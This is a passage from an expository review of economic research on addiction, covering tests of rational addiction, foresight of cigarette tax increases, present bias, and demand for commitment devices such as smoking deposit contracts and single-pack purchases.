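|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.697 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| Finished high school | 0.471 | 0.471 | 1.00 |
| Aged 17–24 | 0.617 | 0.066 | 0.11 |
| Aged 25–64 | 0.506 | 0.285 | 0.56 |
| Aged 65–73 | 0.430 | 0.446 | 1.04 |

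Chaloupka saw these differences as support for Becker and Murphy, since one would expect younger and less educated people to be more present-oriented. The differences are in a plausible direction, but their sizes are implausible. Taken literally, the estimates imply that people who did not finish high school cared 14 times as much about this year as about next year, while the elderly cared slightly more about next year.

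The estimates are probably too imprecise to reveal much about patience. When Chaloupka fixed the discount factor in advance at various values between 0.6 and 0.95, the other results hardly changed. The high school graduates, who looked perfectly patient, showed no measurable response to cigarette prices, so prices are a poor instrument for their smoking.

### Did smokers know what was coming?

Gruber and Köszegi doubt that smokers could have foreseen prices as these tests assume. Most changes in a state's cigarette price come from taxes, and Gruber and Köszegi found 160 tax increases between 1973 and 1996 in the records of state legislatures. Half took effect in the month they passed or the next one. Only 8 passed a year or more before taking effect, and all 8 were later stages of phased increases. To respond to the others a year early, smokers would have had to predict what their legislature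 would do.

Another explanation for the early results is that causation ran the other way. If smoking is declining in a state for other reasons, cigarette companies may raise prices on the loyal customers who remain, and the state may raise its tax to protect its revenue. Low smoking this year will then be followed by high prices next year, even if no smoker looks ahead. Gruber and Köszegi point out that economists in many other fields who find that a future price "affects" present behavior take it as a sign of a problem with their statistical model.

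In the 2000 version of their paper, Gruber and Köszegi checked for this problem by allowing each state its own trend in smoking. The apparent effect of next year's price fell below its standard error. When they used taxes instead of prices, the effect changed sign, and a higher tax next year went with more smoking this year. Comparing year-to-year changes gave the same reversal. Both checks removed the evidence of foresight, but smokers' response to current prices and taxes remained, so the data could still reveal an ordinary demand curve.

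### Addicted to milk

One way to check a test for addiction is to try it on something that isn't addictive. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard equation to Canadian data and found "rational addiction" to milk, eggs and oranges, with milk appearing more addictive than cigarettes.

The likely cause is that people's consumption changes slowly. If each year's consumption of milk keeps 90 percent of the previous year's departure from the average, the best guess for any year gives a weight of about 0.5 to the year before and 0.5 to the year after. Someone who fitted the test equation directly to those data would find a strong habit and a discount factor of 1, although nobody had formed a habit or planned ahead. (The equal coefficients for Chaloupka's high school graduates look much like this pattern.)

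Instruments are supposed to remove such false links, but Auld and Grootendorst found in simulations that they often fail. False positives were likely when consumption was highly persistent, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Using more instruments than the equation needs, a common practice, also caused them. Auld and Grootendorst concluded that data on a country's total consumption over time often can't be used to distinguish rational addiction from simple persistence.

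Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, blame the equation and defend the theory. The standard equation states a condition that the best plan must meet, but other paths meet it too, including some on which consumption grows without limit. Dragone and Raggi instead estimate the plan itself. In the simple case above, it is:

aₜ = λaₜ₋₁ − ψ(pₜ + δλpₜ₊₁ + (δλ)²pₜ₊₂ + …)

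As before, λ is the extra smoking caused by each unit of stock, and the stock here is last year's cigarettes. ψ (psi) measures the response to the current price. The equation no longer includes future consumption, so the researcher doesn't need an instrument for it. Foresight now appears as an effect of next year's price on this year's smoking. With the numbers used earlier, λ is 0.48, and the effect of next year's price is 44 percent as large as that of this year's price.

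In simulated data, the new equation found no foresight where there was none. Dragone and Raggi then applied it to the same Canadian data:

| Good | Effect of next year's price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only the effect for cigarettes is statistically significant, so Dragone and Raggi conclude that cigarettes fit the theory of rational addiction and the foods don't.

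This is an improvement, but the milk result offers limited reassurance. The estimate for milk is twice the size of the one for cigarettes and is statistically indistinguishable from zero only because it is so imprecise. Dragone and Raggi accept an effect of either sign as evidence of foresight, since people may stock up before a price rise, so a more precise estimate of the same size would have made milk appear addictive again. Their simulated series run for 500 periods, while the Canadian series begin in the 1960s and contain at most about 40 annual observations. The new equation also can't rule out reverse causation. If Canadian governments raised tobacco taxes as smoking declined, next year's price would still predict this year's smoking.

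Reed, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Addiction to Soda by Obesity Status*, compared the two equations using monthly purchases by several thousand American households between 2013 and 2018. The standard equation indicated addiction to both sugary soda and low-fat milk, but the new one gave no strong evidence of addiction to either. When they let the strength of addiction vary between households, the standard equation classed more than 20 percent of households as addicted to each drink. Using the new equation, they found significant evidence of rational addiction to soda in 1.01 percent of households, few enough that these could be false positives.

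Purchase data are hard to use in these tests because a household that stocks up one month will buy less the next, which hides a habit. Reed and colleagues describe a model by Gordon and Sun that treats a household's stored goods separately from its addictive stock. Stockpiling alone explains purchases of butter and crackers well, but the model fits cigarette purchases best when it also includes addiction.

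For vaping, Deng, Zheng and Butler (2023) compared myopic, forward-looking and rational addiction models using US store sales and household purchases from 2012 to 2017. Both datasets supported rational addiction to e-cigarettes, and a 1 percent price rise reduced purchases by more than 1 percent. This result deserves some caution because it again relies on purchases as a measure of use.

Some newer research on these goods addresses other questions. Liu and Chen (2025), in *A missing link*, found that Chinese smokers who smoked more also drank more sugary drinks, but they relied on earlier work for the claim that such drinks are addictive. According to HealthDay's *E-Cigarette Taxes Won't Necessarily Cause an Increase in Smoking, Study Says* (2026), higher prices reduced vaping in a sample of 700 adult vapers, without a significant increase in smoking. A myopic vaper would also respond to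 a higher current price, so this finding is not evidence of foresight.

### Taxes announced but not yet in force

Gruber and Köszegi's own test avoids most of these problems by looking at the months between when a tax increase is passed and when it takes effect, when smokers can know about the higher price but don't yet pay it. The gap included at least one full month in 68 of the 160 cases, and the longest was seven months.

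Gruber and Köszegi measured smoking month by month using American birth records, which since 1989 have included whether the mother smoked and how much. From 1989 to 1996, the records covered about 5,300 births in a typical state and month. About 16 percent of the mothers smoked, and all mothers, including nonsmokers, averaged 1.92 cigarettes a day.

Gruber and Köszegi estimated the effects of two tax rates, the one in force and the one already passed into law. The two differ only between the passage of a tax change and the date it takes effect, so an effect of the second rate shows that smokers respond to the future price. Gruber and Köszegi also controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes over time.

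The coefficient on the enacted tax was −0.344, with a standard error of 0.142, so a tax increase of 25 cents a pack reduced average smoking by about 0.09 cigarettes a day, or 4.5 percent, before it took effect. The estimates imply that this was about half of the total reduction.

Cigarette sales, unlike smoking, rose before tax increases took effect. Before California raised its tax from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January 1989, monthly sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6. Gruber and Köszegi found the same pattern across the states from 1982 to 1996, with sales rising significantly once a tax increase had passed. Smokers, rather than shops, probably did most of the hoarding, because ten of the twelve largest recent increases also applied to stock already on shelves. Hoarding also shows foresight, but people stock up on goods that aren't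 addictive too. The fall in smoking is better evidence for the model, because a smoker with no concern for future habits has no reason to smoke less while cigarettes are still cheap.

This result passed the check that the earlier ones had failed. The coefficient was −0.271 with a separate trend for each state and −0.299 in a comparison of smoking before and after each announcement, and both were statistically significant. Shops also didn't seem to be raising prices early. Alaska passed a 70-cent tax increase in May 1997 to start in October, and the price of a pack rose by 4 cents in the summer quarter and 88 cents in the next.

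The political debate over a tax, rather than the coming price, may have led women to smoke less or to report smoking less, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Gruber and Köszegi searched Boston newspapers for extra anti-smoking advertising before two Massachusetts tax increases and found none. They also found that the size of a coming increase mattered, but the fact that one was coming had no significant separate effect. They concede, however, that a larger tax may provoke more debate.

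New mothers are also an unusual group. Those who smoke despite being pregnant may be less sensitive to prices than other smokers, which would make the estimate too low for the general population. But pregnancy gives them a strong reason to cut down, so they may be more willing than other smokers to act on news of a tax.

The test is good evidence that these women, at least, were not completely myopic. It shows that they looked a few months ahead, which present-biased smokers can also do.

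## Why foresight does not separate rational addiction from present bias

Gruber and Köszegi show that present-biased smokers can respond to a coming price rise just as consistent smokers do, so the new mothers who cut down before tax increases could have been either present-biased or consistent.

Smoking now makes next year's cigarettes more enjoyable. Smokers who expect high prices to reduce their smoking next year will benefit less from this, so they have a reason to cut down now. Present-biased smokers give that future enjoyment less weight, but still some, so they also have a reason to cut down.

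The simple version of the test equation shows what this does to the estimates. If only last year's smoking affects this year's well-being, a naive smoker's condition for the last cigarette is:

A − Baₜ + Raₜ₋₁ − μpₜ + βδ(Raₜ₊₁ − H − Kaₜ) = 0

Here aₜ₊₁ is what the smoker now plans to smoke next year. The condition is the same as a consistent smoker's, but with βδ in place of δ, so dividing the coefficient on next year's smoking by the coefficient on last year's gives βδ. Chaloupka's ratio of about 0.70 could therefore come from a consistent smoker with a δ of 0.7, or from a present-biased smoker with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1.

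A coming price rise also gives smokers a reason to smoke more while cigarettes are cheaper. Gruber and Köszegi find that, for time-consistent smokers, the habit effect outweighs this incentive whenever there is adjacent complementarity. Sophisticated present-biased smokers need a stronger habit before they cut down ahead of the price rise.

### What the timing of the response could reveal

In principle, researchers could tell the two types apart by comparing responses to price rises at different distances. Let M be the amount by which a smoker would cut down today if only today's price rose, and let x stand for δ(1 − d). Rearranged, Gruber and Köszegi's formulas for today's cut in response to a permanent price rise are:

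Rise starting today: M + C

Rise starting next period: C = M × [k − x(1 + (1 − β)λ)] / (1 − k)

Rise starting in two periods: kC

The number k is the share of the early response that remains when the rise is one period further away. For a consistent smoker, k is x(1 + λ), and C simplifies to Mxλ / (1 − x(1 + λ)). For a sophisticated smoker, k also depends on β and on the utility function.

As an illustration, let δ = 0.95, d = 0.5, B = 1, R = 0.6 and K = 0.5. The table shows each smoker's cut today as a percentage of the cut they would make if the rise started at once:

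| Smoker | Starts today | Starts next period | Starts in two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100 | 44 | 31 |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.7 | 100 | 36 | 25 |
| Consistent, with a weaker habit and a longer-lasting stock | 100 | 36 | 25 |

The present-biased smoker responds less to any delayed rise than the consistent smoker in the first row does. But each further period of delay reduces both smokers' responses by about the same proportion, because β applies only once.

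The last row shows why these three responses are not enough to tell the two kinds of smoker apart. A consistent smoker with a λ of 0.29 and a d of 0.42 would match the present-biased smoker, whose λ is 0.52, on all three. A researcher would also have to measure how smoking changes after the price rises. One period later, the present-biased smoker's cut in smoking would have grown by 26 percent and the consistent smoker's by 17 percent.

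Gruber and Köszegi's data were far too imprecise for such comparisons. Even when they combined all the months between the passage of a tax and its start, the estimated response was only 2.3 times its standard error. The comparisons require splitting those months into shorter windows, but only 28 of the tax increases from 1989 to 1996 left a gap of at least one full month, and five left more than two.

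A lack of early response would not prove myopia either. Gruber and Köszegi note that if people can only use or abstain, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, neither time-consistent nor present-biased people quit in response to a future price rise. Quitting early would be no easier than quitting when the price goes up, so they wait.

### Foresight in the cue-triggered model

People in Bernheim and Rangel's model also look ahead in the cold mode, so an announced price rise can change their behavior before it takes effect. In the earlier four-state example, suppose someone who has never used the drug has a well-being of 11 per period. Never starting is worth 110 and trying the drug is worth 111, so this person tries it. Now suppose each use will cost an extra 2 units from next period, even in the hot mode. This lowers the value of being in state 1 next period from 100 to about 90, and the value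 of trying the drug now from 111 to about 102. The person no longer tries it, although today's price has not changed.

Someone already in state 1, by contrast, still uses today while the drug is cheap and tries to abstain only once the price has risen. An economist studying only such people might conclude that they were myopic.

A fall in use before a price rise therefore does not rule out cue-triggered mistakes or Bose and Makris's theory, in which use is compulsive but addicts try to manage their future cravings by adjusting how much they consume.

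### A test on Russian smokers

In *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020) tried to distinguish consistent smokers from naive ones using the fuller test equation, which includes last year's and next year's prices. For a consistent smoker, the ratio of next year's coefficient to last year's should be δ for both smoking and prices. Piccoli and Tiezzi argue that naive present bias lowers the smoking ratio but leaves the price ratio at δ, so a gap between the two ratios would indicate naive present bias.

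They used a Russian household survey from 2006 to 2018, in which people reported their daily cigarettes and interviewers recorded prices in local shops. The main sample contained 22,346 observations of 5,789 smokers aged 22 to 74. As instruments, they used earlier smoking and prices. The estimates were:

| | Last year | Next year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.91 |
| Price | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.92 |

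The two ratios are almost equal, and the test did not reject consistency (p = 0.99). Dividing one by the other gives 0.992, which Piccoli and Tiezzi interpret as an upper bound on β.

This is weak evidence that β is close to 1. The standard errors of the two price coefficients are about half the size of the coefficients. If the errors in the four estimates were independent, the standard error of the 0.992 would be about 0.8. The result also depends heavily on the control variables, such as age, sex and working hours. Without them, the same calculation gives 2.3, although β cannot exceed 1 in the model.

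The bound could also be far above the true β. In Piccoli and Tiezzi's model, it equals

[βR + (1 − d)B] / [R + (1 − d)B]

With R = 0.3, B = 1 and d = 0.3, a β of 0.7 gives a bound of 0.91. In simulations reported later, β was always close to the bound, but this example shows that it need not be.

Applying the equation to naive smokers raises a deeper problem. Its derivation assumes that this year's and next year's forecasts of later smoking agree, but a naive smoker keeps expecting to cut down and then revises the forecast. In a follow-up, *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023) accept that planned and actual smoking may differ and treat the difference as measurement error. For a naive smoker, however, that difference results from the bias the test is meant to detect. Clearly different ratios can still count against consistency, but similar ratios do not show that β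 is near 1.

Piccoli and Tiezzi ran a second test, based on the 2000 version of Gruber and Köszegi's paper. It compares two ratios of price coefficients, next year's to the current year's and the current year's to last year's, and it did not reject equality either (p = 0.125). But by their own formulas, neither ratio depends on β, and the two can never be equal. For a time-consistent smoker with a δ of 0.9 whose addictive stock halves each year, the ratios are −0.37 and −2.45. The test therefore failed to reject equality because the estimates were imprecise.

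The 2023 study covered more years and compared smokers aged 21 or younger with those aged 30 to 65. It again found no present bias, but estimated a yearly discount factor of 0.54 for the younger group and 0.97 for the older one. Piccoli and Tiezzi suggest that yearly data may hide present bias, which mainly concerns much shorter delays. They contrast their result with a study of Spanish households by Blow, Browning and Crawford, which used quarterly spending data and did not model addiction. In that study, 2 percent of households behaved consistently with exponential discounting and 45 percent with the present-biased model.

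Both Russian studies followed people only while they smoked. People who quit for good left the sample, so the estimates provide little information about success and failure in quitting, where self-control may matter most.

### Smoking after the French lockdown

Massin and colleagues measured time preferences separately from smoking. In their 2021 survey, people divided €40 between two dates a month apart, and each euro left for the later date would become €1.20. They then made the same choice for two dates about a month further off. The researchers classed people as present-biased if they put more money on the earlier date in the first choice than in the second, and as future-biased if they did the opposite. Some respondents, chosen at random, received the money.

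For each group of smokers, they estimated how strongly smoking during the lockdown predicted smoking about 16 months later, allowing for smoking before the lockdown and other characteristics:

| Group | Smokers in the group | Persistence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 60 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| Consistent | 132 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Future-biased | 54 | −0.39 | 0.28 |

These estimates exclude a few smokers with missing data. A persistence of 1.19 means a difference of one standard deviation in lockdown smoking was associated with a difference of 1.19 standard deviations later. The gap between the present-biased and consistent groups is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few smokers. Present-biased smokers had not changed their smoking more than consistent smokers during the lockdown, so the difference arose afterwards. For alcohol and screen use, Massin and colleagues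 found no clear link with time preferences.

But the survey may not have measured β. The earliest payment was 4 to 37 days away, so if "now" means today, the task could detect a hyperbolic discount curve but not β. Massin and colleagues acknowledge that the delay probably made them miss some present-biased people.

Some answers may also have been careless. Across the whole survey, 23.5 percent of people were classified as present-biased and 21.0 percent as future-biased, which is roughly what random inconsistency would produce. But the answers predicted smoking, which random answers should not do, so the task probably measured a real difference between people. That difference could be a trait that goes with stronger habits, such as impulsiveness, rather than present bias about cigarettes.

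### Why β and δ are hard to separate

The difficulty extends beyond smoking. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, which they posted in 2025, study people who repeatedly choose among a few options while random influences make their choices vary. In a standard version of such a model, a smoker's choices satisfy:

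ln(chance of abstaining / chance of smoking) = u + βδG

Here u is the immediate value of abstaining relative to smoking, and G is the expected future gain from abstaining. For a smoker who abstains on 17 percent of days, the left-hand side is about −1.6. If δ = 1 and G = 12, the smoker could have a β of 0.7 and feel 10 units of immediate discomfort, since −10 + 0.7 × 12 = −1.6, or could equally have a β of 1 and feel 13.6 units.

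Abbring and colleagues prove that, for any choice of β and δ, some set of utilities explains the observed behavior perfectly. More data of the same kind cannot solve this problem, and anyone who infers a person's values from behavior faces it too.

A researcher can make progress with an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that something affects the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate value. An announced tax is one example. If a coming tax raises the future gain from abstaining by 2 units, the left-hand side should rise by 1.4 for the smoker with a β of 0.7 and by 2 for the consistent one.

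One such comparison measures only the product βδ. To estimate β and δ separately, Abbring and colleagues need at least two exclusion restrictions. Even then, several pairs of values may fit, up to a limit that depends on the number of periods or possible states in the model.

The result also requires people to be sophisticated and have correct expectations about how their circumstances will change. The researcher has to know the distribution of the random influences and fix the utility of one option in advance. The method does not easily extend to naive people, which limits its use for smokers, many of whom are too optimistic about quitting.

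Even when these conditions hold, the estimates may be poor. Suppose a unit of benefit has weight βδ if it arrives next period and βδ² if it arrives the period after. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, these weights are 0.665 and 0.632. If errors of about 5 percent in opposite directions change them to 0.70 and 0.60, the implied δ falls to 0.86 and the implied β rises to 0.82. In simulations of a three-period model, Abbring and colleagues could estimate βδ precisely but not β and δ individually.

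They recommend looking more directly for reversals of preference, for example through people's demand for commitment devices.

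## Paying to restrain oneself

If only their actions affect their well-being, time-consistent people might pay for nicotine gum, which makes abstaining easier, but never for a commitment device, which only makes smoking worse. Suppose a smoker can sign a contract today that takes away a deposit if they smoke tomorrow. If abstaining brings 10 units of immediate discomfort and 12 of later benefit, as in the earlier example, a consistent smoker will abstain with or without the contract. A consistent smoker who values the later benefit at only 9 plans to smoke. Under the contract, this person would either smoke and lose the deposit or abstain to keep it and be 1 unit worse off than if they had smoked freely.

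A sophisticated smoker with a β of 0.7 expects to value abstaining at −1.6 tomorrow. A deposit worth 3 units, which the smoker would lose at a later date for smoking, adds 2.1 to that value because tomorrow's self discounts the later loss too. Abstaining is then worth +0.5, so the smoker abstains, gets the deposit back and secures the 1.4 units that abstaining tomorrow is worth to today's self. A fully naive smoker already expects to abstain, so they might sign a free contract out of indifference but wouldn't pay for one.

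In the strict version of Bernheim and Rangel's model, people will pay for a clinic that puts the drug out of reach, but not for a penalty such as losing a deposit if they smoke. They don't need the penalty in the cold mode, where their choices are consistent, and in the hot mode they would smoke anyway and lose the deposit. In Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation model, a penalty can help by making smoking less tempting.

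| Model of the smoker | Might pay for a penalty on smoking | Might pay to put cigarettes out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | no | no |
| Present-biased, fully naive | no | no |
| Present-biased, at least partly aware | yes | yes |
| Projection-biased and unaware of it | no | no |
| Cue-triggered, strict version | no | yes |
| Temptation | yes | yes |

### Deposits against smoking

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a test of a deposit contract for smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Marketers from a local bank approached smokers in the street and enrolled 2,000 of them. They offered 781, chosen at random, an account called CARES (Committed Action to Reduce and End Smoking). Clients put in at least 50 pesos, about $1. The account paid no interest, and for six months clients could add money but not withdraw it. Clients who then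 passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave the other clients' money to charity.

Of the 781 smokers, 83 (11 percent) signed up. The offer raised the chance of passing the six-month test by about 3 percentage points, assuming that everyone who missed the test was still smoking, and by up to 5.8 points under other assumptions. Giné and colleagues put more weight on a surprise test at 12 months, when no deposits were at stake and nobody could prepare by abstaining for a few days. The offer raised the pass rate on that test by 3.4 to 5.7 points, from 9 to 15 percent in the control group.

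The deposits probably don't explain the whole effect. Only 21 of the 83 signers passed the surprise test, which is 2.7 percent of the 781 people who received the offer. Even if none of the 21 would have quit otherwise, they can't fully account for a rise of more than 3 percentage points. Either chance inflated the imprecise estimate, or the offer also encouraged some people who turned it down to quit. Most clients also received weekly visits from a deposit collector, and nobody knows how much of the effect came from those visits, according to *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by the poverty research center J-PAL.

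Signers differed from refusers in ways that suggest partial awareness of a self-control problem. They were more likely to say that they avoided situations that made them want to smoke (66 versus 51 percent). They were also more likely to expect to quit within six months (74 versus 48 percent), but most of them were wrong. Including two people from another group who asked to join, 56 of 85 account holders failed the six-month test, or 66 percent. They lost an average of 277 pesos, nearly three weeks' spending on cigarettes. (Giné and colleagues equate the average final balance of about 550 pesos with six months of cigarettes, but at the 100 pesos a week that smokers reported spending, it would have lasted less than six weeks.)

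Signing up does not prove that a person wants restraint. One man who passed told interviewers that he had joined to save for his wife's medicine. A smoker whose preferences were consistent over time and who was sure of quitting would also lose little by signing, since he would get the deposit back.

Another client worked in a bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her free cigarettes. She said fear of losing her savings helped her refuse them, and that she relapsed some time after getting the money back. In the strict cue-triggered model, that fear could not have stopped her once a cue had put her in the hot mode. But this is one person's recollection, three years after the offer.

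Far more people will accept a reward for quitting than will risk their own money. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), Halpern, French and colleagues randomly assigned smokers to usual care or to one of four programs, two for individuals and two for groups of six. The smokers were employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. One program of each kind offered about $800 for quitting, and the other offered $650 plus the return of a required $150 deposit.

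Smokers accepted the reward programs much more often than the deposit programs, so the reward programs produced more sustained abstinence overall. But Halpern and colleagues estimated that 13.7 percent of participants would have accepted either type, and among these people the deposit programs worked better.

Even these acceptances are weak evidence of demand for commitment because the terms were generous. A smoker with a 19 percent chance of quitting could expect to come out slightly ahead, since 0.19 × $650 is more than 0.81 × $150. A consistent smoker might sign for that reason alone. Those who refused may have doubted they would succeed, lacked $150 or disliked the risk of losing it.

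### Giving up money for certain

A choice that costs money even when the person succeeds is much harder to reconcile with consistency. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, offered such choices to cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. For three weeks, 229 men visited a study office each evening and took a breath test. Under the sobriety incentives, a man received 120 rupees if he arrived sober and 60 if he had been drinking. About a third of the men could choose, for each week, between these incentives and a fixed payment.

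A consistent man who expected to be sober on most days might choose the incentives over a fixed 90 rupees. He would have no reason to choose them over a fixed 120, and choosing them over 150 would cost him at least 30 rupees a day. Yet about half the men chose the incentives over 120 rupees, and about a third chose them over 150. Thirty rupees was roughly a tenth of a driver's daily earnings, and a man who turned down the 150 lost 90 rupees on days when he arrived drunk.

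The men probably understood what they were giving up. Surveyors checked their comprehension, and demand for the incentives did not fall when the men chose again in later weeks. Experience with the incentives seems to have increased demand, since men whom Schilbach had assigned to them were later more likely to choose them than men who had always received a fixed payment. Some men may have chosen the incentives to please the researchers, which Schilbach can't rule out but considers less likely with so much money at stake.

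This level of demand is unusual. In an experiment with American students that Schilbach cites, 59 percent accepted a free commitment, but only 9 percent accepted one that cost 25 cents. Schilbach suggests that the drivers knew their weakness better than the students did, since they had been drinking for more than a decade on average.

The incentives raised the share of men who arrived sober by about 13 percentage points, but total drinking hardly changed because the men mostly postponed their drinks until after the visit. Their choices therefore show that they wanted to be sober during the day, but not that they wanted to give up alcohol.

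### Buying one pack at a time

Smokers can also restrain themselves by buying fewer cigarettes at a time. Ho (2026), in *Self-Control and Overconsumption*, studied purchases by 10,607 smokers at 121 convenience stores in Maryland between 2020 and 2024. Many of the stores offered discounts such as a dollar off two packs. When a discount was available on their usual brand, 23.7 percent of smokers never bought two packs, and 12.6 percent always did.

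After 54 percent of single-pack purchases, smokers returned for another pack within two days, and they did so about as often when they had passed up a discount. Smokers who usually ignored the cigarette deals did not dislike discounts in general, since they saved an average of 11 cents from similar deals on drinks, compared with 12 cents for other smokers.

Purchase rationing makes sense as a commitment device only if having a second pack makes people smoke more. A simple comparison can't show this, because people who plan to smoke more also buy more. Ho therefore used the discounts as an instrument. They typically lasted for months, so their timing did not depend on an individual's cravings. They raised the chance of buying two packs by 4.4 percentage points. If smoking had stayed constant, a second pack would have doubled the time until the next purchase. Instead, it lengthened that time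 by only 48 percent, which implies that daily smoking rose by 35 percent (2/1.48 = 1.35).

This calculation assumes that smokers buy cigarettes only when they run out and don't share the second pack. Some of the extra smoking could also be rational. Ho calculates that the discount, about 5 percent of the price, would raise smoking by only 3.5 percent. But people who regularly buy two packs also make fewer trips. Ho values a trip at $9, so they save another $4.50 on each $11 pack. That saving might lead even a smoker with consistent preferences to smoke more, but it would not explain why other smokers refuse the second pack.

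To estimate how many smokers know their own risk, Ho adapts Bernheim and Rangel's model. The smoker chooses between one pack and two in the cold mode. The second pack then acts as a cue, which may trigger a hot mode in which the person smokes twice as fast as planned. Bernheim and Rangel assume that people know how likely this is, but Ho allows them to underestimate it:

| Type | Share of smokers | Actual chance of oversmoking after buying two packs | Chance the smoker expects |
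|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| Partially naive | 29% | 47% | 21% |
| Naive | 20% | 47% | 0% |
| Casual | 14% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, smoking an unplanned pack costs the smoker about $33 in well-being, plus $9 for the earlier trip to the store. Leaving aside delay and minor inconvenience, buying two packs saves about $10, from a $1 discount and one fewer trip. The sophisticated smoker expects to lose 0.47 × $42, or about $20, and so buys one pack. The partially naive smoker expects to lose about $9 and is close to indifferent, while the naive smoker expects to lose nothing and buys two.

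Ho does not test whether cues cause the extra smoking. The data cover purchases, not where people smoked or what they had just seen, and Ho assumes that the second pack is a cue. Present bias could produce the same behavior. Without a spare pack, the next cigarette requires a trip to the store, and this immediate effort would help restrain a present-biased smoker. A sophisticated one would buy single packs for that reason.

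The share of smokers of each type also depends heavily on the model. The sophisticated smokers in Ho's simulations buy two packs on only 5.7 percent of trips, so there can be little direct evidence of how fast they smoke when they have a second pack. The model gives them the same 47 percent risk as naive smokers. Ho acknowledges that some people may buy single packs out of routine, to keep to a budget or to avoid looking like heavy smokers.

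If the estimates are right, American law bans a useful commitment device. Since 2009 it has prohibited packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes, mainly to keep cigarettes too expensive for teenagers. In Ho's simulations, sophisticated smokers would choose a ten-cigarette pack on 19 percent of trips even if it cost as much as a pack of 20. The small pack would reduce total smoking by about 0.8 percent at that price, and by about 4.5 percent at 60 percent of the full price. Ho leaves out any effect on teenagers who have not yet started smoking.

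### Commitments that fail

A partially naive person may choose a penalty that is too weak. Suppose a smoker has a β of 0.7 but expects it to be 0.8. They predict that abstaining tomorrow will be worth −0.4, so a deposit of 1 unit, which they expect to add 0.8, seems sufficient. When tomorrow comes, abstaining is worth −1.6 and the deposit adds only 0.7. The smoker smokes, loses the deposit, and is worse off than without the contract.

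Some of the CARES clients may have made this mistake. All 56 who failed had opened their accounts with the minimum deposit. *When Commitment Fails* reports a similar result from a field experiment in which low-income people chose a savings plan and their own penalty for falling behind. The offer increased savings on average, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties that were too small. A failed contract may still have been a reasonable gamble. Several clients told Giné and colleagues that they had failed to quit but had spent less on cigarettes.

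People may also sign contracts for reasons unrelated to self-control. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) points out that when few people want something, simple errors inflate demand for it. If 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing the wrong option, 14 percent will sign. Others may say yes because they feel pressured or assume that researchers wouldn't offer something useless.

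Carrera and colleagues looked for such effects among 1,248 members of an American gym. They offered a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only for making at least 8, 12 or 16 visits in the next four weeks. At those thresholds, 64, 49 and 32 percent, respectively, chose the conditional payment. They also offered $80 only for making *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 visits, and between 27 and 34 percent chose that over the guaranteed $80.

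Carrera and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that about half of the gym members who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Someone who struggles to exercise enough has no use for a contract that penalizes exercise, so this suggests that error or a tendency to say yes explains much of the demand for these contracts, though it doesn't show which matters more.

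Other results support the same conclusion. Whether people accepted a contract had little relation to their estimated present bias or their awareness of it. Demand for the contracts to exercise more fell when Carrera and colleagues told members that people at their gym tended to overestimate their future visits. These contracts increased exercise, but they estimate that the average person who accepted one ended up $8 to $19 worse off, depending on the target, partly because many missed it and lost the $80.

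The same study found better evidence of self-awareness by a different method. A consistent person who expects to make eight visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. Members valued such incentives at more than their expected earnings, which implies that they would pay $1.78 to $3.00 to get themselves to make one more visit. This measure is more reliable because errors in people's valuations tend to cancel out in an average, whereas errors in yes-or-no choices don't. (Researchers have also asked smokers to value future incentives to abstain.)

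Low demand for commitment is also hard to interpret. Suppose the benefit of abstaining is always 12, but the discomfort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 15 on a given day. A sophisticated smoker with a β of 0.8 abstains whenever the discomfort is below 9.6. A binding commitment would make this person abstain on the other days too, when the discomfort averages 12.3. Because that is more than the benefit, the smoker refuses the commitment despite being fully aware of the bias. Carrera and colleagues show that with even moderate uncertainty of this kind, many present-biased people should turn down commitments.

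### Which models the evidence excludes

The Chennai drivers' choices are the hardest to explain away. If the third of them who turned down 150 rupees did so to stay sober, they were neither time-consistent in Becker and Murphy's sense nor fully naive about present bias. Unnoticed projection bias can't explain their choice either. Nor can the strict cue-triggered model, since a man in the cold mode would not pay for a penalty that has no effect in the hot mode. The remaining explanations are present bias that the drivers were at least partly aware of, temptation, and a version of the cue-triggered model in which expected consequences can weaken an impulse.

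The smoking studies rule out fewer of the models. A consistent smoker might sign up for CARES or the CVS deposit program, and smokers could buy single packs because of either present bias or a fear of cues. The 89 percent of smokers who turned down CARES could fit any of the models, because there can be good reason to refuse whether a smoker is consistent, naive, or sophisticated but unsure how hard quitting will be.

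## Field experiments that measure habit, self-control and misprediction together

Signing a deposit contract suggests that a smoker foresees a self-control problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is or how much of it the smoker fails to foresee. Several field experiments try to measure both. Researchers ask people to predict their future use and to say what a future payment for abstaining or cutting back would be worth to them, then observe what they do.

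### What predictions and valuations reveal

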